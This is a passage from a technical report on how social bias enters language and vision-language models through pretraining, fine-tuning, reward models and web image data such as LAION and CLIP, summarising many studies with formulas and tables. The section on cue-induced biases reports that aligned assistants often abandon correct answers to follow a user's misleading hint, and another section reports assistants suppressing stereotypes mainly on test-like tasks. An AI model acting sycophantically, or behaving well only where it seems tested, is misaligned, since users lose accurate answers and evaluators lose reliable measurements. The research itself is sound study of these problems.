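The toxicity classifier gives a second reason. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned one of the identity terms from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained classifier kept almost the same biases (a correlation of 0.93), and it flagged a text consisting only of the word "gay". When they also left out pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, which was not significant. But leaving out pretraining isn't a practical remedy, because a classifier without it was right only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary one.

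Either source was therefore enough to produce much of the bias. If a researcher removes one and the bias remains, the removed source may still have been harmful, because the other may have produced the bias instead.

### Debiasing that partly survived

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also used RoBERTa and found that some debiasing does carry over to a later round of fine-tuning. One problem they studied was hate speech classifiers that flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They fine-tuned the model on one dataset with a debiasing objective, discarded its final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without debiasing.

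The objective in the first stage was

L = L_task + α · Σ φ(w, x)²

where the sum runs over the group names w in a sentence x, and φ measures how much the model's prediction changes when a program removes the name. A classifier that calls a sentence hateful mainly because it contains "Muslim" has a large φ and pays a large penalty.

Jin and colleagues used posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each score below is the sum of the differences between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate, ignoring sign, so lower is better.

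| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset first, no debiasing | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with debiasing | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Debiasing on the final dataset itself | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement in the third row came from the extra dataset rather than from debiasing, and the rest is small compared with the variation between runs. The effect of debiasing was clearer when both stages used halves of the Gab dataset, with corresponding scores of 21.5, 17.7 and 10.0. Debiasing therefore survives further training best when the two stages are similar, but even then it is less effective than debiasing the final task directly.

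Debiasing a model before fine-tuning does not always work. Training on biographies before a task about which person a pronoun refers to raised the gender gap from 8.0 to 10.5 points, and debiasing the first stage reduced it only to 9.3. Freezing the debiased weights during the second stage did not generally help either. It lowered the false-alarm score from 12.2 to 7.8 on Gab but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 on Stormfront, and it made all the classifiers less accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has too little capacity to learn the new task and relies on simple cues such as group names.

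### Why the results disagree

Steed and Jin used the same model, so the model can't explain why their results differ. Their debiasing methods are a more likely explanation. Steed and colleagues subtracted a direction from RoBERTa's vectors, and the model could then relearn the same association from hundreds of thousands of biographies. Jin and colleagues trained the model to make a decision without relying on group names, and the next task required nearly the same decision. They also found that the penalty had left φ insensitive to small changes in the weights, so the second round of training was less likely to restore the reliance on group names. Steed and colleagues regard the two results as compatible, since Jin's remedy is itself a form of fine-tuning.

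The task probably explains much of the disagreement with the cross-tuning experiment. A classifier learns from many labelled examples of the exact decision it will make, so if the labels or descriptions are biased, pretraining can add little. Instruction data cover thousands of unrelated requests, few of which involve belief bias or the gender of nurses, so on such subjects the model depends on its pretraining. The chatbots trained on LIGHT and ConvAI2 fit this explanation, since only LIGHT's unbalanced conversations made the Reddit model much more biased.

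The results also depend on the choice of measure. Steed's upstream test measures the probability of a pronoun, and the downstream test measures how often a classifier is right, so the two can diverge even if the model's associations stay the same. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a thesis on this problem, concludes that many published results contradict each other because of minor differences in their metrics, and that the most commonly used upstream measure doesn't predict downstream fairness.

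*Bias after Prompting* avoids this by using one measure throughout. It gives a model sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and compares how often the model links each occupation to "he" and to "she". Across 40 occupations, the biases of pretrained models correlated with those of their instruction-tuned versions at more than 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. This means the relative biases of the occupations barely changed, but it doesn't show whether the biases shrank, since the correlation would be 1 even if fine-tuning halved every bias. Instruction tuning did reduce them somewhat. In a related comparison, putting the task to Llama 3 70B as a question lowered its average bias on ambiguous sentences from 38% to 17%, while the correlation across occupations stayed above 0.9.

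Pretraining seems to largely determine which occupations a model links with women, but the strength of the link can change a lot afterwards. A user would mostly notice the strength. These correlations also don't establish a cause, because instruction data may contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining text, a problem that Steed's regression brought out.

### Reward models

The reward model that scores an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning usually starts as a language model itself. Its developers make it output a single number r instead of text, and train it on pairs of replies of which people have marked the better one:

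L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores much higher than the rejected one. Because the reward model also contains a pretrained model, an assistant can take on biases from that model as well as from the one it was fine-tuned from.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data, one on each base. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favored variants of "Freedom".

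Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship"). Over 27 positively worded questions, the Llama reward models systematically ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. For negative questions, such as one about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

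Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma themselves, both after instruction tuning and before it. To look for other differences, they scored every token y by

½ · (p(y) + q(y)) · (log q(y) − log p(y))

where p is its probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The logarithms show which model favours the token, and the average in front keeps out tokens that neither model would ever use. "Freedom" came out at the top of the list and "Love" at the very bottom apart from a formatting symbol. The gap between these two words appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion weights, and it mostly widened with size.

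Preference data narrowed the difference but did not always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same 77,000 preference pairs with identical settings. The two models moved closer together during the first third of training, then stopped with a gap remaining. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also had a large gap. However, that team had added a loss term to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values as well.

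A preference for "love" over "freedom" involves no difference between groups, so it is not a social bias, but it could contribute to one. Psychologists have used the same two dimensions to study how letters of recommendation describe women and men, and a reward model that favours one kind of praise might affect such letters. Christian and colleagues did not test this, and the single-word answers they studied are very different from letters.

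Results are less consistent when gender bias is tested directly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares five strong reward models whose preference data partly overlapped. Skywork-8B strongly favoured male forms across most occupations, while ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference on the same measure. The overlap in preference data evidently didn't give the models the same gender bias. But the models differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show that their pretrained bases caused the difference.

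### Expressed and encoded bias

*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether alignment training, which is meant to make an assistant helpful and harmless, removes a biased association or only keeps it out of the replies. The study measured bias in the replies (expressed) and in the internal vectors (encoded) of three small assistants, built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Both measurements used the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse".

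For the expressed bias, each assistant continued the prompts 60 times per profession, and a larger model labelled each continuation as female, male or neutral. The score for a profession is

bias = (n_F − n_M) / (n_F + n_M + n_N)

where the n's count the three labels. For the encoded bias, the researchers found the direction in the assistant's internal vectors that separates "she" from "he" and "woman" from "man". They measured where each profession lies along it, and compared the spread of the professions with their spread along 200 random directions.

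All three assistants were still heavily biased after their developers' instruction tuning. Llama's score for "electrician" was −0.90, so at least 54 of the 60 continuations described a man. The "alignment" in the title refers to an additional round of fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples, mostly adapted from published tests of gender bias. This extra round changed the score for "electrician" to −0.17. But the professions were still spread almost as widely along the gender direction as before, and more widely than along random directions. Their order along the gender direction still matched the biases that Llama had expressed before the extra round.

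To check whether Llama uses this direction when it writes, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed it from the vectors at every layer. The polarisation of the professions, which measures how far their scores spread around the average, fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Chand and colleagues had less success with projection, but they applied it to at most five layers and scored the model on sentences it was given, not on text it wrote. The drop to 0.08 doesn't prove that the model's gender associations for electricians have changed, because a model that can no longer represent gender may write "they", and neutral text counts as unbiased.

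An instruction designed to elicit stereotypes brought the fine-tuned Llama's polarisation back up to 0.39, which shows that fine-tuning had not removed the association. This is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a model that answers such an instruction with stereotypes is partly doing what the user asked.

The extra fine-tuning lowered Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English. More worryingly, it did not lower polarisation in bedtime stories about the same professions, although nobody had asked for stereotypes. OpenAI also found the most harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT's stories. Perhaps the fine-tuning reduced stereotyping only in the kind of short, structured text that bias tests contain.

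*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes a similar pattern in commercial assistants, which suppressed stereotypes in tasks that looked like bias tests but not in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on one question-answering task, where about 0.5 is neutral and lower scores mean answers that go against the stereotype. Grok-4.1 averaged above 0.82 across all the tasks and rarely refused. The paper attributes Grok's consistency to a lack of safety alignment, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

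*Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, using two versions of Llama 3 70B that share their pretraining. Alignment lowered the measure of explicit racial bias from 49.6% to 8.13%. It also made the model more likely to associate "black" with guilt, negativity and weapons in indirect tests, where the word could mean a race or a colour. The paper suggests that the aligned model reads the ambiguous word as a colour, so whatever caution it has learned about race doesn't apply. The drop in explicit bias is harder to interpret than it looks, because the study counts deviations from 50% in either direction as bias, and by that standard the original model was already balanced.

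### Biases that appear with alignment

*Aligned but Blind* suggests that alignment can make a bias worse as well as hide it. Much more evidence of this comes from biases unrelated to social groups. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a misleading cue changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The cue might be a user's remark that C seems right, or worked examples in the prompt with wrong answers. They counted the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

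| Model family | Switched answers, pretrained model | Switched answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The raw counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a pretrained model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers to abandon. OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, allows a fairer comparison. The pretrained model switched on 5.3% of the questions it could answer without a cue. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first stage of its alignment, it switched on 57.7%. The internal direction that distinguishes switched from unswitched answers had also nearly reached its final form by then, so the later training on preferences and rewards can't be the main cause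 in this model.

This is harder to reconcile with the cross-tuning experiment than it first appears. Both teams found that pretrained models barely show certain biases and that fine-tuning brings them out. Itzhak and colleagues assign the main role to pretraining, because it determined which biases appeared and in which direction. Gupta and colleagues assign it to alignment, because the behaviour is nearly absent in models that haven't been aligned. Gupta's team did not swap training data between its five model families, so it can't say how much the pretrained model influences what alignment produces. However, the internal directions for different cues overlapped strongly in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama, which suggests that the pretrained model has some influence.

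Following a user's hint is also close to what instruction tuning is meant to teach. A model that has learned to use everything in the prompt will probably use a bad suggestion too. The largest BlenderBot's response to names may have a similar explanation. In Gupta's assistants, subtracting the internal direction for a cue recovered 7% to 20% of the lost answers, at a strength that kept at least 90% of the unaffected ones correct. This gain is modest, and changing the fine-tuning data might achieve more.

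Qwen is the exception in the table because its pretrained model switched more often than its assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but could not test it. If they are right, a "base" model may already have an assistant's habits before a developer fine-tunes it.

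## A chatbot that sees pictures: Multi-Modal BlenderBot

The chatbots described so far take only text as input. Multi-Modal BlenderBot, which Shuster and colleagues built at Facebook in 2020, can also discuss a photograph. It could inherit bias from three sources: a language model pretrained on Reddit comments, an image encoder, and five sets of conversations written by crowdworkers.

Shuster and colleagues settled on Faster R-CNN, an encoder that turns a photograph into 100 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model, first on captions for about 120,000 photographs from the COCO collection, mixed with more Reddit comments, and then on five conversation datasets. The largest of the five, Image-Chat, has over 400,000 utterances and is the only one with pictures.

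### Styles in Image-Chat

In *Image-Chat*, Shuster, Humeau and colleagues (2018) randomly drew two styles for each photograph from a list of 215 that included "Sweet", "Skeptical" and "Childish", and asked two crowdworkers to comment on the picture in those styles. They wanted conversations that people would enjoy and told the workers not to write anything racist, sexist or otherwise discriminatory. But some styles are negative, so a worker assigned "Cruel" had to write something cruel.

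Multi-Modal BlenderBot receives a style as part of its input, much like a control token, so whoever runs it can choose the style. Shuster and colleagues had it comment on pictures from Image-Chat in one style at a time and counted the comments that a classifier flagged as offensive. The last column of the table shows results for a version trained to avoid gendered words, which is discussed below.

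| Style | Offensive comments, image model | Offensive comments, version avoiding gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 3.34% | 2.64% |
| Relaxed | 16.86% | 7.30% |
| Angry | 79.46% | 77.46% |
| Cruel | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| "Positive/neutral" | 16.88% | 9.82% |
| "Negative" | 67.20% | 71.96% |

The last two rows come from models that mostly saw these two general labels in training instead of a specific style.

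The classifier also flagged 35.76% of the crowdworkers' own opening comments. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reports that what appears to be the same classifier flagged 16.5% of people's replies on Reddit and 3.9% of those in ConvAI2. Comments that researchers had commissioned were therefore flagged about twice as often as Reddit replies. Hardly any of the model's comments contained a word from a list of obscenities, even in the "Cruel" style (0.06%), so the classifier mostly flagged hostility expressed in ordinary words.

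Image-Chat includes hostile styles by design and labels each one, which makes the hostility easy to control. When set to "Cheerful", Multi-Modal BlenderBot is offensive about a tenth as often as the people it learned from. Style labels also work without pictures. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller, text-only model with them, and the classifier flagged 4.9% of its "Cheerful" replies to Reddit conversations and 85.9% of its "Cruel" ones. Control is weaker once a conversation is under way. With the "positive/neutral" label, Multi-Modal BlenderBot's second-turn replies were offensive 7.0% of the time after a comment in a positive style and 13.0% after one in a negative style.

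Social bias requires a difference between groups, so a chatbot that is equally cruel about everybody is not socially biased. Nobody compared Multi-Modal BlenderBot's cruel comments on photographs of women with those on photographs of men, so these findings do not establish whether it is socially biased.

One of the styles, "Maternal (Mother-like)", does carry a gender stereotype, however. Asked to comment on a landscape in this style, the model wrote that it would love to bring its children there to show them the beauty of the earth. The reply contains no gendered words, so counting such words would miss the link between mothers and childcare that the model learns from the label. Stereotypes that crowdworkers wrote into their comments without noticing have no label, so nobody can switch them off in this way.

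### Fewer gendered words, or a better balance?

Shuster and colleagues worried that the model might misgender a person in a photograph and that it had learned gender bias from its training text. So they trained a version with the control tokens for gendered words that Dinan and colleagues had used on LIGHT, and always set the tokens to call for replies with no such words. To test it, they gave each model conversations from ConvAI2 and counted the replies with at least one male word and those with at least one female word. A reply with both kinds counted in each total.

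| Source of the replies | With male words | With female words | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.80% | 5.25% | 1.1 to 1 |
| BlenderBot (text only) | 5.55% | 3.25% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Multi-Modal BlenderBot | 6.25% | 3.90% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Version avoiding gendered words | 0.65% | 0.85% | 0.8 to 1 |

BlenderBot uses male words about as often as people do in these conversations, but female words far less often. The image model uses both slightly more often than BlenderBot, in almost the same proportion, so training on pictures and captions did not noticeably change the imbalance. That imbalance most likely comes from Reddit, since ConvAI2 is evenly split between male and female words.

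The remedy cut male words nearly tenfold and female words between fourfold and fivefold. The last row isn't good evidence of a bias towards women. All the percentages are multiples of 0.05, which suggests 2,000 test conversations, the number that Xu and colleagues used. If so, the last row represents 13 replies with male words and 17 with female words, and a difference of four replies could easily be chance. So few gendered words remain that we can no longer tell from this test whether they are balanced.

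Even BlenderBot's ratio of 1.7 to 1 is uncertain. Xu and colleagues, in the same laboratory, tested what seems to be the same chatbot on the same dataset and found male and female words in nearly equal shares of its replies (4.3% and 4.1%). Their figures for people also differed (8.1% and 6.2%), so the two teams probably used different conversations or word lists.

Xu and colleagues also tested BlenderBot on Reddit conversations, where the imbalance is much larger and the effect of the remedy is easier to see.

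| Replies to Reddit conversations | With male words | With female words | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.2% | 5.15% | 2.8 to 1 |
| BlenderBot | 10.4% | 2.7% | 3.9 to 1 |
| BlenderBot avoiding gendered words | 4.4% | 1.5% | 2.9 to 1 |

Here the chatbot amplified the imbalance in people's replies. The remedy more than halved the number of replies with male words, but they still outnumbered replies with female words by about three to one. The remedy makes a chatbot mention gender less, but whether it also makes the chatbot more balanced depends on the conversation.

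The earlier table shows that avoiding gendered words also made the replies less offensive. Shuster and colleagues overstate this when they write that it did so for every style, since the rate of offensive replies for "Negative" rose by almost five points. The large drop for "Relaxed" is hard to interpret because toxicity classifiers can flag text because it contains a word for a group of people, as Steed and colleagues found with "gay". Some of the relaxed comments that the classifier flagged may have been harmless remarks about women.

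### What the raters thought

Avoiding gendered words did not measurably lower the image model's human ratings. Raters who read text-only conversations split evenly between the original model and the version that avoided gendered words, and 52% thought the original sounded more human. People who chatted with the models rated the original 4.70 out of 5 for engagingness and the other version 4.59. When raters compared first comments on a picture, they preferred the original 54% to 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

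These comparisons could only have detected a large loss. In the same results, a split of 59% to 41% was not statistically significant, so there can't have been many more than a hundred ratings per pair of models.

The choice of pictures is a more serious limitation. For the human evaluations, Shuster and colleagues used only photographs without recognizable people. A reply about a mountain or a fountain loses little by avoiding "he" and "she", so we can't learn from the ratings whether replies about people became awkward or vague. This matters because misgendering people was one of the two reasons for the remedy.

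### What the image encoder contributed

The gendered-word test used conversations from ConvAI2, which have no pictures, so the image encoder had no input. The small differences between BlenderBot and Multi-Modal BlenderBot can therefore only come from changes in the language model's weights. How often Multi-Modal BlenderBot says "he" or "she" about a photograph is unknown.

Some of Multi-Modal BlenderBot's gendered words can have nothing to do with the people in a picture. Shown a mountain view and told to be "Sweet", the model replied, "I would love to take my wife here for our anniversary." Told to be "Empathetic" about some flowers, it mentioned its grandmother's garden. The model invented both women, so these words must come from what it learned about how people talk. A simple count of gendered words in replies to pictures would include them, so a good test would have to separate words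 about the person shown from words about relatives the model invented.

Shuster and colleagues measured how much pictures improve the model's predictions. At the first turn of an Image-Chat conversation, the model receives only a style and a picture. When trained on the four text datasets alone, it had a perplexity of 38.94 on the crowdworkers' opening comments. Adding Image-Chat to the training data without the pictures reduced this to 16.03, and including the pictures reduced it to 13.66. Most of the improvement came from learning how people write in Image-Chat and what each style sounds like. Raters still preferred comments from a model given the pictures to comments from one that never had them, by 80% to 20%.

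The picture's influence also fades quickly. In the Image-Chat paper, Shuster and colleagues had an earlier model pick the real next comment out of 100 candidates. Without the picture, its success rate fell from 54.0% to 18.3% at the first turn, but only from 44.8% to 43.1% at the third, when it could rely on the conversation so far. If a chatbot like this takes on bias from its image encoder, most of that bias would probably appear in the first reply.

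Besides the versions with Faster R-CNN, Shuster and colleagues trained versions with another image encoder, ResNeXt, and versions without pictures. They compared the two encoders only on perplexity, and used the versions without pictures only to judge quality. With little extra work, they could have run all of them on photographs of women and men and compared the replies, which would have given a first direct estimate of how much the encoder contributes to bias. Ramos and colleagues later made an estimate of this kind with ten encoders.

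Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, tried something similar on models that write captions. They removed the gendered words from each caption and trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in the picture from the words that were left. Their score for a model is

LIC_M = (100/N) · Σ sᵢ · cᵢ

where N is the number of captions, cᵢ is 1 if the guess for caption i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and sᵢ is the classifier's confidence. A classifier that learns nothing is right half the time with a confidence of one half, which gives 25.

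The captioning model OSCAR scored 48.5. When Hirota and colleagues covered the person in each picture, the score fell to 39.7, and when they also covered the object most closely linked with gender, it fell to 39.0. They conclude that the language model produces a large part of the bias. This is plausible, but a picture with the person covered still shows the baseball field or the kitchen, and the classifier could predict the gender from a caption that only names the place. The 14 points that remain above 25 are therefore better read as an upper limit on the language model's share.

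### "They look like a nurse"

A chatbot that never writes "he" or "she" can't misgender anyone, and the remedy achieves this in nearly every reply, but it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the chatbot from the start of this report stopped using gendered words, "She looks like a nurse" would become "They look like a nurse", and it could still describe a man in the same scrubs as a doctor.

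Captions show how much the remaining words can reveal. With the gendered words removed, the nine models that Hirota and colleagues tested all scored between 43 and 51, and people's own captions scored a little under 40. A mention of a white dress and an umbrella was enough for the classifier to be confident that the caption was about a woman. (That much is partly a matter of what people wear, so not every point above 25 is a stereotype.)

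Getting the gender right doesn't solve this problem either. One of the nine models used the Equalizer, an earlier method that makes a captioning model base its gendered words on the person instead of the background. It reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7%, but the score for the other words rose from 46.7 to 51.3. Hirota and colleagues suggest that putting more emphasis on identifying gender also makes a model use more words that fit that gender, including words for things that aren't in the picture.

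Neutral wording can also hide a model's assumptions. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four newer models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used neutral words. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, all four called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. A forced guess exaggerates small leanings, because a model that finds "male" only slightly more likely may give that answer every time. The pictures were also computer-generated, and some figures may have looked more male than the person who checked them noticed. Even so, a developer who read only the descriptions would have concluded that three of the models did not assume the workers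 were male.

The remedy also removes gendered words that are correct and useful. A user who shares a photograph of her wife and daughter would probably find it odd if the chatbot kept calling them "people". In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should use neutral words only when the picture leaves the gender unclear. They used 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ only in gender to find the gender directions in a captioning model's internal vectors. Their method removes these directions by projection, like the methods that Chand and colleagues tested on language models, but only if a picture's vectors extend less than a certain distance along the main gender direction. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the person's gender is unclear. In their example, the method changes the description of a skateboarder from "a young man" to "a person", but the model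 still describes a woman on the phone as a woman.

This is a more sensible goal than avoiding gendered words everywhere, but the method relies on the model's own vectors to decide which pictures are unclear. If a model has learned to associate skateboards with men, a skateboard alone might push the vectors past the threshold, and the method would leave the mistake in place.

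## From web images to the image encoder: LAION-400M and CLIP

The image encoder in Multi-Modal BlenderBot learned from photographs that people had annotated by hand, while CLIP, which many later chatbots use, learned from pictures and text on the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying text. They collected the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. This limit stopped common subjects from crowding out rare ones, but it did not balance the people shown within a subject, so nearly all the pictures found for "nurse" could have been of women.

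### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces one vector. In contrastive training, the encoders learn to match a batch of N pictures to their N captions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. They had first trained a model to write each caption word for word, but it learned to recognise objects roughly twelve times less efficiently than the contrastive model.

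For picture i and caption j, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors and divides it by a number τ, called the temperature:

s_ij = cos(I_i, T_j) / τ

The loss is

L = −(1/2N) · Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ]

The first logarithm is of the probability CLIP assigns to the correct caption for picture i, and the second is of the probability it assigns to the correct picture for caption i. The loss falls when the vectors of a matching pair move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart.

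An invented batch contains three image-caption pairs. The first picture shows a woman in scrubs in a corridor, with the caption "a nurse at work". The second shows a man in the same scrubs and corridor, with the caption "a doctor at work". The third shows a dog. The table gives the similarities for the woman's picture and the resulting probabilities, with τ at 0.07.

| The woman's picture | "a nurse at work" | "a doctor at work" | "a dog in the snow" |
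|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| Similarity after training | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 79% | 19% | 2% |

At first, CLIP can rule out the dog caption but can't choose between the other two. The two hospital pictures differ only in the person's gender, so the loss can fall only if the encoder uses it. Training changes the encoder's weights to move the woman's picture towards "nurse" and away from "doctor", so other pictures of women will move in the same direction.

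A later batch may contain a female doctor and push the other way, but the pushes cancel only if the captions are balanced. Suppose that whenever a batch offers both captions, "nurse" is the right one for 70% of the women in scrubs. The average loss is lowest when CLIP gives "nurse" a probability of 0.7, which requires

cos(picture, "nurse") − cos(picture, "doctor") = τ · log(0.7 / 0.3)

With τ at 0.07, the initial value Radford and colleagues used, this gap is 0.059. CLIP adjusts τ during training and can lower it to 0.01, where a gap of 0.0085 is enough. A bias in CLIP's vectors that looks negligible can therefore determine which caption ranks first. The gap also matches the captions exactly, so the loss does not push to reduce it.

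### Labelling 200 million people

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M, an open image collection of similar size drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The OpenCLIP project has trained its own CLIP models on it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in these pictures to compare the data with the models. LAION distributes only links to the pictures, but about 90% were still online when the team downloaded them in 2022.

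A detection program drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is hard to recognise in them. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 of these, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used them to train a smaller classifier. That classifier then labelled the whole collection.

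They followed the same procedure for race and ethnicity, using seven categories plus "unclear". To find enough examples, they first selected pictures whose captions contained words connected with a category, such as country names.

Two people checked 648 pictures by hand. The classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. For race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

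κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.654 with each other and 0.638, on average, with the classifier. The classifier therefore agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, but people often disagree about race, especially over who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

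Men made up 42% of the boxes and women 35%. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear race label.

### Crime and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of the selected pictures with its share of the whole collection. The share of selected pictures was 57% higher for men, 51% higher for Black people and 206% higher for Middle Eastern people. It was 22% lower for White people and for East Asian people.

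They also scored the captions with VADER, the sentiment tool that Liu and colleagues used on Twitter replies. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women were negative. The rate was highest for captions for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

The Middle Eastern figures may be too high. The classifier learned this category from pictures whose captions contained related words, and many of these pictures may have come from news reports. If it learned to rely on clothing or surroundings typical of such reports, it would exaggerate the link with crime and war. A caption with a crime word may also be about a victim, a judge or an actor. Contrastive training can still teach a model to associate the group with the word in all of these cases.

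A further analysis looked for topics that were unusually common for one group, using descriptions of each person that a vision-language model had written. The measure was pointwise mutual information,

PMI(i, t) = log( P(i, t) / (P(i) · P(t)) )

which is positive when group i and topic t occur together more often than they would by chance. Typical topics included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault or injury for Black men, and management and ageing for White men.

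### What the linear fit establishes

To find out how closely CLIP's gender bias follows its data, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures that had it in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. This was the bias in the data. The bias in CLIP for a word c was

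d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) over pictures of women − mean cos(y, c) over pictures of men] / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the similarities over all the pictures. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the second number from the first. The line explained 71% of the variation between words when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. The researchers also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw people for each word and counted the women. Here the line explained 64% and 63%.

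Simple counting predicts the bias very well. The 60–70% describes differences in bias between words, not how much of the bias comes from the data or how much balancing the data would remove. The line would fit just as well if CLIP's bias were shifted towards men by the same amount for every word, or if CLIP doubled every imbalance in its data, so the fit can't show whether CLIP amplifies the bias.

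It is also weak evidence about cause. The weights of a CLIP model are random at the start, so the model must have learned from its data that sailors are usually men. But the pairs the researchers counted may not be the ones responsible. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, and the counts from LAION-400M predict its bias about as well as they predict CLIP's. Counts from any large sample of the web might do the same, because such samples share the same stereotypes. A word can also acquire a bias indirectly. If "sailor" often appears with "beard", the model may associate it with men even if the collection has as many female sailors as male ones. Girrbach and colleagues leave such indirect links to future work. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't white.

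### Balancing the data and training again

Changing the counts and retraining the model is a stronger test of cause. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 150 models trained on WebLI, Google's collection of web images. Their algorithm removed about 10% of the image-text pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation.

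The researchers measured two biases. Representation bias is a tendency to favor one of the labels "man" and "woman" over the other for pictures that give no evidence of gender. Association bias is a difference in how strongly the model links an occupation with men and with women. Balancing the data reduced both biases. The models compared differed only in their data, so the data must have caused at least part of each bias.

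Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even when that data made up only a tenth of its training, while association bias depended on the total time the model had trained on balanced data, whether early or late. A developer who briefly fine-tunes a finished encoder on balanced pictures could therefore correct its default gender but would leave most of its stereotypes about jobs in place.

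Even balancing from the start left much of the association bias. In one test, SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, had to choose whether a picture of a man or a picture of a woman showed, for example, a nurse. The table shows the gap between choosing the man and choosing the woman for the occupation where that gap was largest.

| Source of the test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
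| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

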